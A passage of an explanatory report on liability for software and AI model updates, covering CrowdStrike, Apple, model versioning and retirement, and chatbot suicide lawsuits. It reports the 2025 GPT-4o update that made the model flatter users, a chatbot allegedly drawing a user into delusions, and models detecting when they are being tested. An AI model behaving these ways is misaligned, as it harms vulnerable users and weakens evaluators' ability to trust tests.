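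In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike, but news accounts disagree about how much survived. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had thrown out most of it. Both accounts are consistent with the survival of the most important claim, gross negligence. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, so that claim may let Delta avoid the liability limits in its agreement. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects those limits to keep any award in the "single-digit-millions".

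The gross negligence claim is about testing. In her decision, the judge noted Delta's allegation that a trial on a single computer would have revealed the error, Stempel reported for Reuters. She was deciding only whether Delta could try to prove this. If Delta wins on that basis, other companies would have a reason to test their updates rather than stop making them.

The trespass claim is more of a problem for companies that push out updates automatically. CrowdStrike argues that its contract allowed it to enter and update Delta's systems. ch-aviation, an aviation news service, reported that Delta accuses CrowdStrike of secretly changing how it delivered updates, and the judge found the allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. A developer that hosts its own model avoids this problem because it changes software on its own machines.

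CrowdStrike told investors in June 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence, and nothing suggests the case has ended since. A federal court dismissed a separate suit by stranded passengers because, as CrowdStrike explained, federal airline law overrides state claims related to airline services. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Investors also lost their suit, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

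The company's accounts give a rough idea of what the outage has cost it:

| Period | Outage-related expenses, after insurance |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $60.1 million |
| Year to January 2026 | $117.7 million |
| February to April 2026 | $18.1 million |

The total is about $196 million, or 2% of the roughly $10 billion in losses that Musser attributes to the outage. It excludes the special packages that CrowdStrike gave customers but includes legal fees and other costs that didn't compensate anyone. If Delta recovered all $500 million, the share would rise to about 7%. In the notation of the patch decision, *b* is small, which makes careless updates a bigger worry than products going without updates.

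### Why American software makers rarely pay

Delta's difficulties are typical. Software companies usually disclaim most promises about quality in their contracts and cap what a customer can recover, often at the fees paid. Under the economic loss rule, customers generally can't sue in tort for purely financial losses, because the general duty to take reasonable care covers physical injury but not accidental financial loss. A shop owner who loses $50,000 in sales because of a bug in an accounting program will probably have only the contract to rely on, while a patient who is overdosed because of a bug in an infusion pump can sue in tort.

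Most reform proposals would make software companies liable only when hackers exploit a vulnerability. Musser, writing as a law student at New York University, finds this limit strange. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian maker of accounting software, causing losses similar in scale to those from CrowdStrike's faulty update. Linkos could hardly have stopped such capable attackers. Yet these proposals would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike, because no hacker exploited CrowdStrike's mistake.

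Musser also points out that people can't always tell in advance whether a bug is a vulnerability. A company that had to pay for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs would have reason to rush out patches that close minor security holes but break customers' systems. The patch decision gives the same result when *a* is high and *b* is low.

Musser would instead limit who can sue. Developers would owe a duty of care only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one, and courts would judge their work much as they judge a doctor's or lawyer's in a malpractice case. Delta could sue under this approach, but its stranded passengers could not. The limit is meant to keep a single error that causes losses throughout the economy from bankrupting a company.

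A malpractice standard would suit updates fairly well, because a court would ask how carefully the developer tested and released the change. A developer that took sensible precautions would not be liable for a side effect it could not reasonably have caught. Much would depend on whether developers could still cap their liability by contract. If they could, large customers' contracts might take away the right that the standard gave them.

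Musser's definition of software includes AI models. The proposal would make the most difference where an AI system causes its customers financial loss, such as when a coding agent deletes a company's database. It would matter less for the chatbot with the self-harm flaw, because a suicide attempt is a physical injury and the economic loss rule doesn't protect the developer. Chatbot makers may therefore face a greater risk of liability than most software companies have, so the software industry's record is a limited guide to them.

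### Apple's slower iPhones

Consumers have occasionally won money over an update. By 2016 some iPhones with worn batteries were switching off without warning. In January 2017 Apple released an update that prevented many of these shutdowns by slowing the processor at moments of high demand, but it didn't clearly tell owners about the slowdown. Apple confirmed the slowdown and apologized that December, after a software developer published speed tests that revealed it.

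Owners sued Apple for trespass, computer intrusion and misleading customers. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay at least $310 million to settle the American class action and another $113 million for claims by state authorities. The French consumer authority fined Apple €25 million for failing to inform owners.

Apple had reason to make the fix, since a phone that suddenly dies can leave someone unable to call for help. Its legal trouble came largely from not telling owners that the fix slowed their phones. Many bought a new phone when a cheap battery would have restored the old one's speed. After the scandal, Apple cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 and let owners turn the slowdown off. Later in 2018, it openly extended the fix to newer iPhones. One company's behavior proves little, but Apple evidently didn't conclude that such fixes were too risky to make.

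Apple's experience shows that it is risky to fix a product without telling users when they can measure the change. Chatbot users would find it harder to prove that a model had changed, because its answers vary even when the model stays the same.

### Slow patches without much liability

Software makers and their customers often leave known flaws open for weeks or months, even though American law has rarely made the makers pay for financial losses. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the problems it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These vendors knew that Project Zero normally publishes the details after 90 days, so other flaws may well take longer to fix.

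Customers then delay installing the patches. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches examined vulnerabilities that the American government had listed as already exploited by attackers. Organizations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch became available, and about 8% were still open after a year. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

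Fear that a fix will lead to a lawsuit probably does not explain most of these delays. Customers have to test a patch against their own systems and schedule restarts, and an outage like CrowdStrike's gives them a sensible reason to wait. Vendors have to find the cause, write the fix and check it on many versions. Slow patching in AI would therefore not be good evidence that liability was responsible, although lawyers' advice might still cause a few of the delays.

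Publicity seems to make vendors release patches faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a vulnerability became public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Disclosure warns attackers as well as customers, so vendors hurry partly because the danger is greater. Publicity could have much the same effect on the developer of a hosted chatbot, and the fix would reach most users without their having to install it.

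## How AI developers version, patch and retire models

When the developer of a hosted chatbot fixes the model in its own app, everyone who opens the app gets the fix. A business that built its product on the same model may have chosen to stay on an older version without the fix. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow this until they retire the version, so a known flaw can stay in use for months after the developer has written a fix.

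### Fixed versions and moving names

A business names a model in each request it sends through the API. Some names refer to a fixed snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI dated August 6, 2024.

Developers point other names to new models over time. "Chat-latest" gives a business whichever model paying ChatGPT users currently get, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed it to a new version in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI recommends "chat-latest" for trying out improvements and a named model for finished products. Google similarly recommends that most finished apps use a "stable" model, which "usually" doesn't change, and it emails customers two weeks before changing what a "latest" name refers to.

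Businesses want fixed versions because they test their products against one model. For example, an accounting firm's software might use a model that reads invoices and replies with only a number. If a new version puts the number in a sentence, the software may stop working, even if the new version reads invoices better. OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns that behavior changes between snapshots and that customers must keep measuring it. A firm that has to repeat weeks of tests for every new version has good reason to skip most new versions.

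### How long a version lasts

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It retired eight models in the year to December 3, 2026. They lasted 12 to 25 months from the date in each model's name, with a median of about 13½. Customers had more than six months' warning for Claude Opus 3 and almost four for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

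OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and much less, such as two weeks, for previews. It reserves the right to move faster when "safety or compliance concerns" require it. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for several snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and didn't explain why in its schedule.

When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail and the customer has to choose a replacement, whereas Google increasingly redirects requests to a newer model. Google had used Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, as its example of a stable model name. On October 8, it announced that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, now went to that model's successor. Google had not warned of these changes in its release notes,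 though it may have emailed customers. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's later announcements, shows the company doing the same with other models.

| Model | Released | Retired or rerouted | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
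| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | August 2024 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 29 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the release notes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 15, 2026 (planned) | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

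The dates can also depend on where a customer buys the model. Google Cloud, Google's platform for larger businesses, publishes a separate schedule, under which each of the four Gemini 1.5 versions lasted exactly a year. Anthropic's partners, including Amazon, set their own dates for some of the services that offer Claude.

AI developers release new versions much faster than they retire old ones. OpenAI released ten general-purpose text models through its API between July 9 and November 17, 2026, by a count from its changelog and the community tracker endoflife.date. Each time a developer with that many models in service finds a flaw, it has to decide how many of them to fix.

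### How a fixed version delays a fix

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's customers could still use six versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5. If Anthropic trained better answers about self-harm into the next Opus, customers on those six would get no benefit until they switched. Anthropic also has a "legacy" category for models that customers can still use but that it will no longer update. No model was in it on that date, but any model placed there would stay unchanged even if a worthwhile fix existed.

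A longer notice period can lead to more injuries. Suppose a flaw causes ten serious injuries a month, and 40% of the model's use is on a snapshot. The developer releases a retrained version without the flaw and announces on the same day that it will retire the snapshot. If all the customers on the snapshot wait for the deadline, roughly four injuries a month will continue. Six months' notice would lead to 24 more injuries, compared with about eight for 60 days' notice. The notice period protects businesses from disruption, but the people at risk are mostly those businesses' users, who may not know that a safer version exists.

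The developer can avoid most of this delay by putting the fix outside the weights. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor that checks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. OpenAI could presumably improve such a monitor without changing the model. A developer can also apply a stricter filter to every snapshot on the same day, and customers don't have to repeat all their tests, though the filter might begin to block chapters from a publisher of crime novels.

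A model can change even when its name stays the same. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models received images. It kept the names and advised customers who used images to run their tests again. Customers got the fix without asking for it. Updating models this way makes it easier to deliver safety fixes, but it can also mean that a business that has just finished testing has to test again.

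### What users learn from release notes

A developer that retrains a model has no equivalent of a programmer's list of changed lines of code, because training adjusts a huge number of weights at once. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, OpenAI described a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It added that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

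After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. It now announces many small updates. But its notes on several changes to its faster "Instant" models in early 2026 describe a better tone and fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers, and list no known limitations. OpenAI has been more candid in other notes. In February 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally cut the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking under one setting, and that the mistake had lasted since January 10.

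OpenAI also announced its October 2025 safety update, including that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model. A user may not notice the switch mid-conversation, because ChatGPT identifies the model in use only when asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a change to a deployed model going wrong. When OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals to score each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

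A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect if it was flattering them. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, the term for this kind of flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

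OpenAI later wrote that its testers usually build an evaluation to detect a particular bad behavior, so they can miss a new kind of failure. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested. A small trial with real users avoids some of these problems but can miss rare harm. If an update pushed one user in 100,000 toward a dangerous decision, a trial with 10,000 users would probably include no cases.

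The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it finished restoring the old version around Tuesday, so most users had the flawed model for about four days. The company then changed its process:

- Problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when OpenAI has no precise measure of them.
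- OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its checks before deployment.
- It planned to let volunteers try some updates first.
- It promised to give its hands-on testers' doubts more weight.

These steps make every update slower and more expensive, including safety updates, but they look worthwhile after a mistake on this scale.

OpenAI published its account within a week of withdrawing the update and disclosed that its testers had had doubts. A plaintiff hurt by the flattering version could try to quote that account in court, but fear of lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from publishing it. However, the account came out several months before the first wrongful-death suit over GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of how open the company would be today.

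OpenAI also withdrew an update to o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but the company's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not publish the size of the increase or the kind of content flagged.

### Grok's old instructions

Changing a model's instructions can go wrong even faster than training it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, accidentally restored old instructions that altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

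xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It had also published the prompt two months earlier, after Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed that episode on an unauthorized change to the prompt. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders inspect the instructions, but it evidently didn't stop xAI from making a second mistake with them.

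OpenAI edited a prompt to limit the damage from a GPT-4o update, while xAI caused harm by changing Grok's instructions. Both changes took effect quickly. That speed makes such changes useful, but it also spreads mistakes quickly, so they are worth reviewing first. If liability led a developer to delay new instructions for an hour to test them, the public would probably benefit. However, neither the GPT-4o update nor the Grok change was a safety update, so they provide little evidence of how often safety updates backfire.

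### Measuring what gets worse

Outsiders have tried to measure such side effects since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In their most famous result, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it wasn't, so the test showed a change in GPT-4's usual answer but little about its ability to identify primes. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. They had also reported that much less of GPT-4's code would run as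 written. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The code itself was no worse, but a business whose software ran the answers directly would still have had a broken product.

The safety results attracted less attention. Within three months, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. With a prompt designed to get around its safeguards, the share fell from 78% to 31%. Without that prompt, GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, became slightly worse over the same period, going from 2% to 8%.

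Such a study is possible only while the old version is still running, and Anthropic lists the loss of comparative research as a drawback of retiring models. More recent measurements often come from developers, such as the o4-mini flags and the before-and-after scores OpenAI published in October 2025. Developers know their own models best, but they also choose which tests to publish. A change in one score may also come from a new habit in the model's answers, as it did with the prime-number questions, so judging whether an update made a model more dangerous also requires reading the answers.

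### Retiring a model people like

Retiring a model removes its flaws, but also the qualities users value. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some paying users objected, saying they needed more time to move creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI quickly restored it for them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) recounts.

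On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company later gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until April 3, and existing conversations moved to newer models. Two 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o remain available through the API until January 2027, eleven months after ordinary users lost the model.

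OpenAI gave several reasons for retiring GPT-4o: only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, newer models had gained a friendlier personality and more ways to customize it, and the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Even 0.1% of 100 million users would be 100,000 people. The percentage also understates demand among people who had the choice, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

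Patching GPT-4o might have upset nearly as many people as retiring it did. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern, and the warmth that some users wanted back may be part of what makes a few of them rely on a chatbot too much. If OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o to remove that warmth and kept the name, its admirers might not have accepted it as the same model. In the patch decision, *L*, the business lost because people dislike the fix, would be high whether OpenAI patched the model or retired it.

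Anthropic has tried to make retirement easier to reverse. In November 2025, it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires and write a report on it. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, because nobody has to keep computers ready to run them.

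Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic again cites cost and complexity as the reason for retiring past models. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made an exception and kept Opus 3 available to paying users.

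Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models may also matter in court, although Anthropic does not present it that way. If someone sues over a retired model, experts could run the preserved weights and measure how often the model gives the harmful answer, which could help either side. A company whose main aim was to limit its liability might instead prefer to delete old weights once the law allowed it.

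### Weights that anyone can download

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. It can't retire gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b the same way, because it published their weights in August 2025. Even if OpenAI deleted the official download, people who already had the files could keep running and sharing them.

When OpenAI retires a hosted model, it also shuts down the variants that customers trained from it. But a business that retrains its own copy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss can run the result for as long as it likes. If OpenAI then published safer weights, the business would probably have to repeat its retraining and tests to benefit, which could take weeks.

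A company can host a model and also let others download it. Google offers Gemma 4, released in April 2026, through its own API and also publishes the weights. It could move its API customers to a repaired version overnight, while everyone running a private copy would still have the old one. Because the EU's test of control depends on an ability to supply updates, it fits hosted models more easily than downloaded ones.

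### Whether developers mention liability

In the statements described here, no company gives liability as a reason to change, keep or retire a model. OpenAI cites low usage and wanting to focus on newer models. Anthropic cites cost and the need to free up capacity for new releases. Google also cited capacity when it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. OpenAI's exception for "safety or compliance concerns" comes closest to a legal reason, but it only lets the company shorten the notice period.

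A company's silence about legal motives is weak evidence that it had none, because announcing them would be unwise. People were already suing OpenAI over GPT-4o when it retired the model. If OpenAI had publicly attributed the retirement to those suits, the plaintiffs would have quoted the statement, and a California court might have let a jury hear about the retirement in a strict liability claim.

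The circumstances of GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT fit a commercial explanation better than a legal one, though they don't rule out a legal one. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, along with the original GPT-5 models, which were only six months old. A company clearing out old models to save money would do much the same. OpenAI also left the 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o in the API for almost another year, which would be odd if its lawyers considered the model too dangerous to keep. They may have been less worried about those snapshots because most of the businesses that use them don't offer companionship to lonely people.

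## American lawsuits and bills on harm from AI models

OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over GPT-4o when it withdrew the model from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs accuse the company of changing ChatGPT for the worse and of failing to fix faults it knew about, so their suits are directly relevant to whether liability discourages fixes. An earlier suit against Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, produced the first important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

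### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In court papers, plaintiffs' lawyers in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) call hers the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company. Garcia's claims included negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn.

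Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's suit go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned faults in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, an age limit is clearly a product feature, but answers about self-harm are harder to classify because retraining changes both how a model works and what it expresses.

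Garcia also pointed out that Character.AI raised its age rating in Apple's app store from 12+ to 17+ in about July 2024, some five months after Sewell's death. Rule 407 would probably have stopped her from using the change to prove a defect. She also alleged that the founders had known of the danger from the start, since Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot of theirs over safety concerns.

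In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose. Other courts may follow Conway's ruling but are not required to.

### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April, after months of increasingly long conversations with GPT-4o. They amended their complaint on October 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The new version, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*, includes strict liability and negligence claims over both design and warnings. Its main allegations about changes and unfixed faults are these:

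| Allegation | Type | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse self-harm content with an instruction to stay in the conversation | Change | May 8, 2024 |
| OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content | Change | February 12, 2025 |
| OpenAI could stop harmful conversations automatically, as it did with some copyright requests, but didn't use this for self-harm | Unfixed fault | Until Adam's death |
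| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and nobody intervened | Unfixed fault | Until Adam's death |
| OpenAI knew that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations | Unfixed fault | Acknowledged August 26, 2025 |
| OpenAI kept its design despite warnings that users were becoming dependent on GPT-4o | Unfixed fault | Before the suit |
| OpenAI left GPT-4o available to minors | Unfixed fault | After the suit |

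The first change came five days before GPT-4o's launch but about 18 months after ChatGPT's, so it counts as a change after release only if the product is the chatbot rather than the model. The Raines also allege, in the standard wording of a product claim, that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's exclusive control. That wording suits a car better than a hosted model, which never leaves its developer's control.

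Both changes were to OpenAI's published guidelines, which it has called the Model Spec since May 2024. TIME describes the 2022 version as guidance for training ChatGPT. Changing the guidelines doesn't by itself alter a model's weights, so the Raines will probably need internal records to show when GPT-4o's answers changed. They point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The increase fits their account, but a worsening crisis could also have caused it.

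It is also unclear how strict the old rule was. The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of the subject, but OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't cover users describing their own distress. The Raines date the rule's removal to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another, and elsewhere describe the Model Spec as requiring refusals.

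### A safety update or a loosened safeguard

OpenAI could defend the 2024 change as a safety update, since a flat refusal might leave someone in crisis feeling rejected. Under the new guidance, ChatGPT was to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. It was not to "change or quit the conversation", or to encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines reply that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking and that the instructions contradicted one another. A jury may have to decide whether OpenAI made a careful attempt to help that went wrong or gave up a safeguard for commercial reasons.

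The Raines can also use the old rule to argue that a safer design was feasible, by pointing to ChatGPT's earlier refusals. Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of those refusals, because they came before Adam's death.

This could discourage a developer from trying a strict fix. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with the self-harm flaw releases its filter, finds that it blocks too many nurses, and loosens it a month later. Anyone injured after that can cite the stricter filter as proof that more protection was possible. A developer that expects this may start with a weaker filter, or keep an overly strict one for too long. But if plaintiffs could never mention an abandoned safeguard, developers would face less legal risk when they removed one to increase usage.

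### How OpenAI's own publications became evidence

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In their amended complaint, the Raines quote this as an admission that OpenAI knew of the fault and kept the product on sale.

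The Raines also cite the tests that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but it scored 73.5% in the longer exchanges that OpenAI used to test GPT-5. By testing GPT-5 more realistically, OpenAI produced evidence against GPT-4o. A company worried only about lawsuits might have left GPT-4o out of the comparison, but then outsiders could not have seen how much GPT-5 had improved.

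The Raines argue that OpenAI's later fixes are inadequate, rather than treating them as admissions of fault. They call the parental controls cosmetic because parents must find them and turn them on, and they stress that OpenAI hasn't restored the refusal rule. They also allege that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, although OpenAI promised alerts when reviewers saw signs of acute distress. In California a jury may hear about these changes under *Ault*, at least in the strict liability claims. But the Raines' case would have been stronger if OpenAI had made no fixes.

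The plaintiffs also want the court to order OpenAI to make changes, including mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Such an order would require OpenAI to make these updates, but it could also keep a safeguard in place after clinicians came to regard it as harmful.

OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 answer, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. Murphy did not decide in that order whether ChatGPT is a product. Nothing suggests that the case has gone to trial since.

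### Did safety changes slow down after the lawsuits?

One of the other 11 suits also relies on a change after release. Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, used ChatGPT as an ordinary work tool for nearly two years. In Tech Justice Law's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he alleges that it then changed without warning and drew him into delusions.

More suits have followed. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) adds a claim of negligent entrustment, or handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. OpenAI could reduce that risk by banning a user, without changing the model. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns another suicide that followed conversations with GPT-4o, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits on October 16.

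| Date | Lawsuits | Safety changes the companies announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI: stricter content limits for minors, and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI: a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | – | Character.AI: activity reports for parents |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI: break reminders (August 4); plans for better safeguards in long conversations (August 26) |
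| September 2025 | Three more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI: parental controls |
| October 2025 | The Raines amend their complaint | OpenAI: a model retrained to handle distress; Character.AI: an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | – |
| January 2026 | Character.AI settles with Garcia and others | OpenAI: automatic estimates of users' ages |
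| February 2026 | The court coordinates 12 suits against OpenAI | OpenAI: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| April–June 2026 | Doe and Carrier sue OpenAI | – |
| October 2026 | Three more suits against OpenAI | – |

Major announcements came faster after the first suits, and there is no sign that either company stopped making safety changes. Character.AI announced new limits as soon as Garcia sued and a separate model for teenagers within days of the Texas suit. OpenAI announced parental controls and a retrained model within about two months of *Raine*. A dash means only that the table lists no major announcement. OpenAI made other changes in 2026, such as the notes that carry context from earlier conversations.

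Still, the suits may not have caused the increase. OpenAI had introduced break reminders three weeks before *Raine*. According to Fortune (2025), the company also credited GPT-5, released earlier that August, with progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance. OpenAI's post on the day of the suit described work that must have begun earlier.

Both companies also faced pressure from government officials and the press. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned chatbot companies about harm to children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, and Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. Newspapers covered these events closely. Meta wasn't a defendant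 in either case, but in late August, after Reuters reported on its internal rules, it also announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers.

A before-and-after comparison of two companies can't separate these causes. It also misses any fix that a company considered and dropped on a lawyer's advice, because companies don't announce those. Announcements are also a poor measure of safety. Character.AI's largest change, for example, was to stop teenagers from using its main feature, which did not fix the model.

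### When the developer cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company also told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that liability causes AI companies to fail.

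Character.AI's bankruptcy is evidence that an injured person may win a case and collect little. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a bid of just over $32 million for its platform and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a license to its technology. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy generally come first, and people with unpaid injury claims usually share what is left with other creditors.

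If claimants against a failing company receive 20 cents on the dollar, both *a* and *b* in the patch decision are 0.2. A fix that prevents harm worth 10, causes harm worth 2 and costs 2 to make would benefit society by 6. The company would save 2 in liability but spend 2.4 (2 on the fix and 0.4 in liability for the harm it causes), so it would leave the flaw alone. A company running out of cash may also be unable to pay for the fix.

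According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Unlike the current owner, a buyer that owes nothing for past injuries can announce a fix without adding to its liability for them, so *P* falls to about zero. Ben-Shahar's remedies aim for the same result, but in this sale the earlier victims may lose their claims against the business.

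That protection has limits. General Motors sold its business through a bankruptcy in 2009, and in 2014 the new company recalled millions of cars over an ignition switch that people at the old company knew was faulty. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the sale couldn't block claims from owners who had never received proper notice. A buyer of an AI company therefore has good reason to ask about any faults the seller found but didn't disclose.

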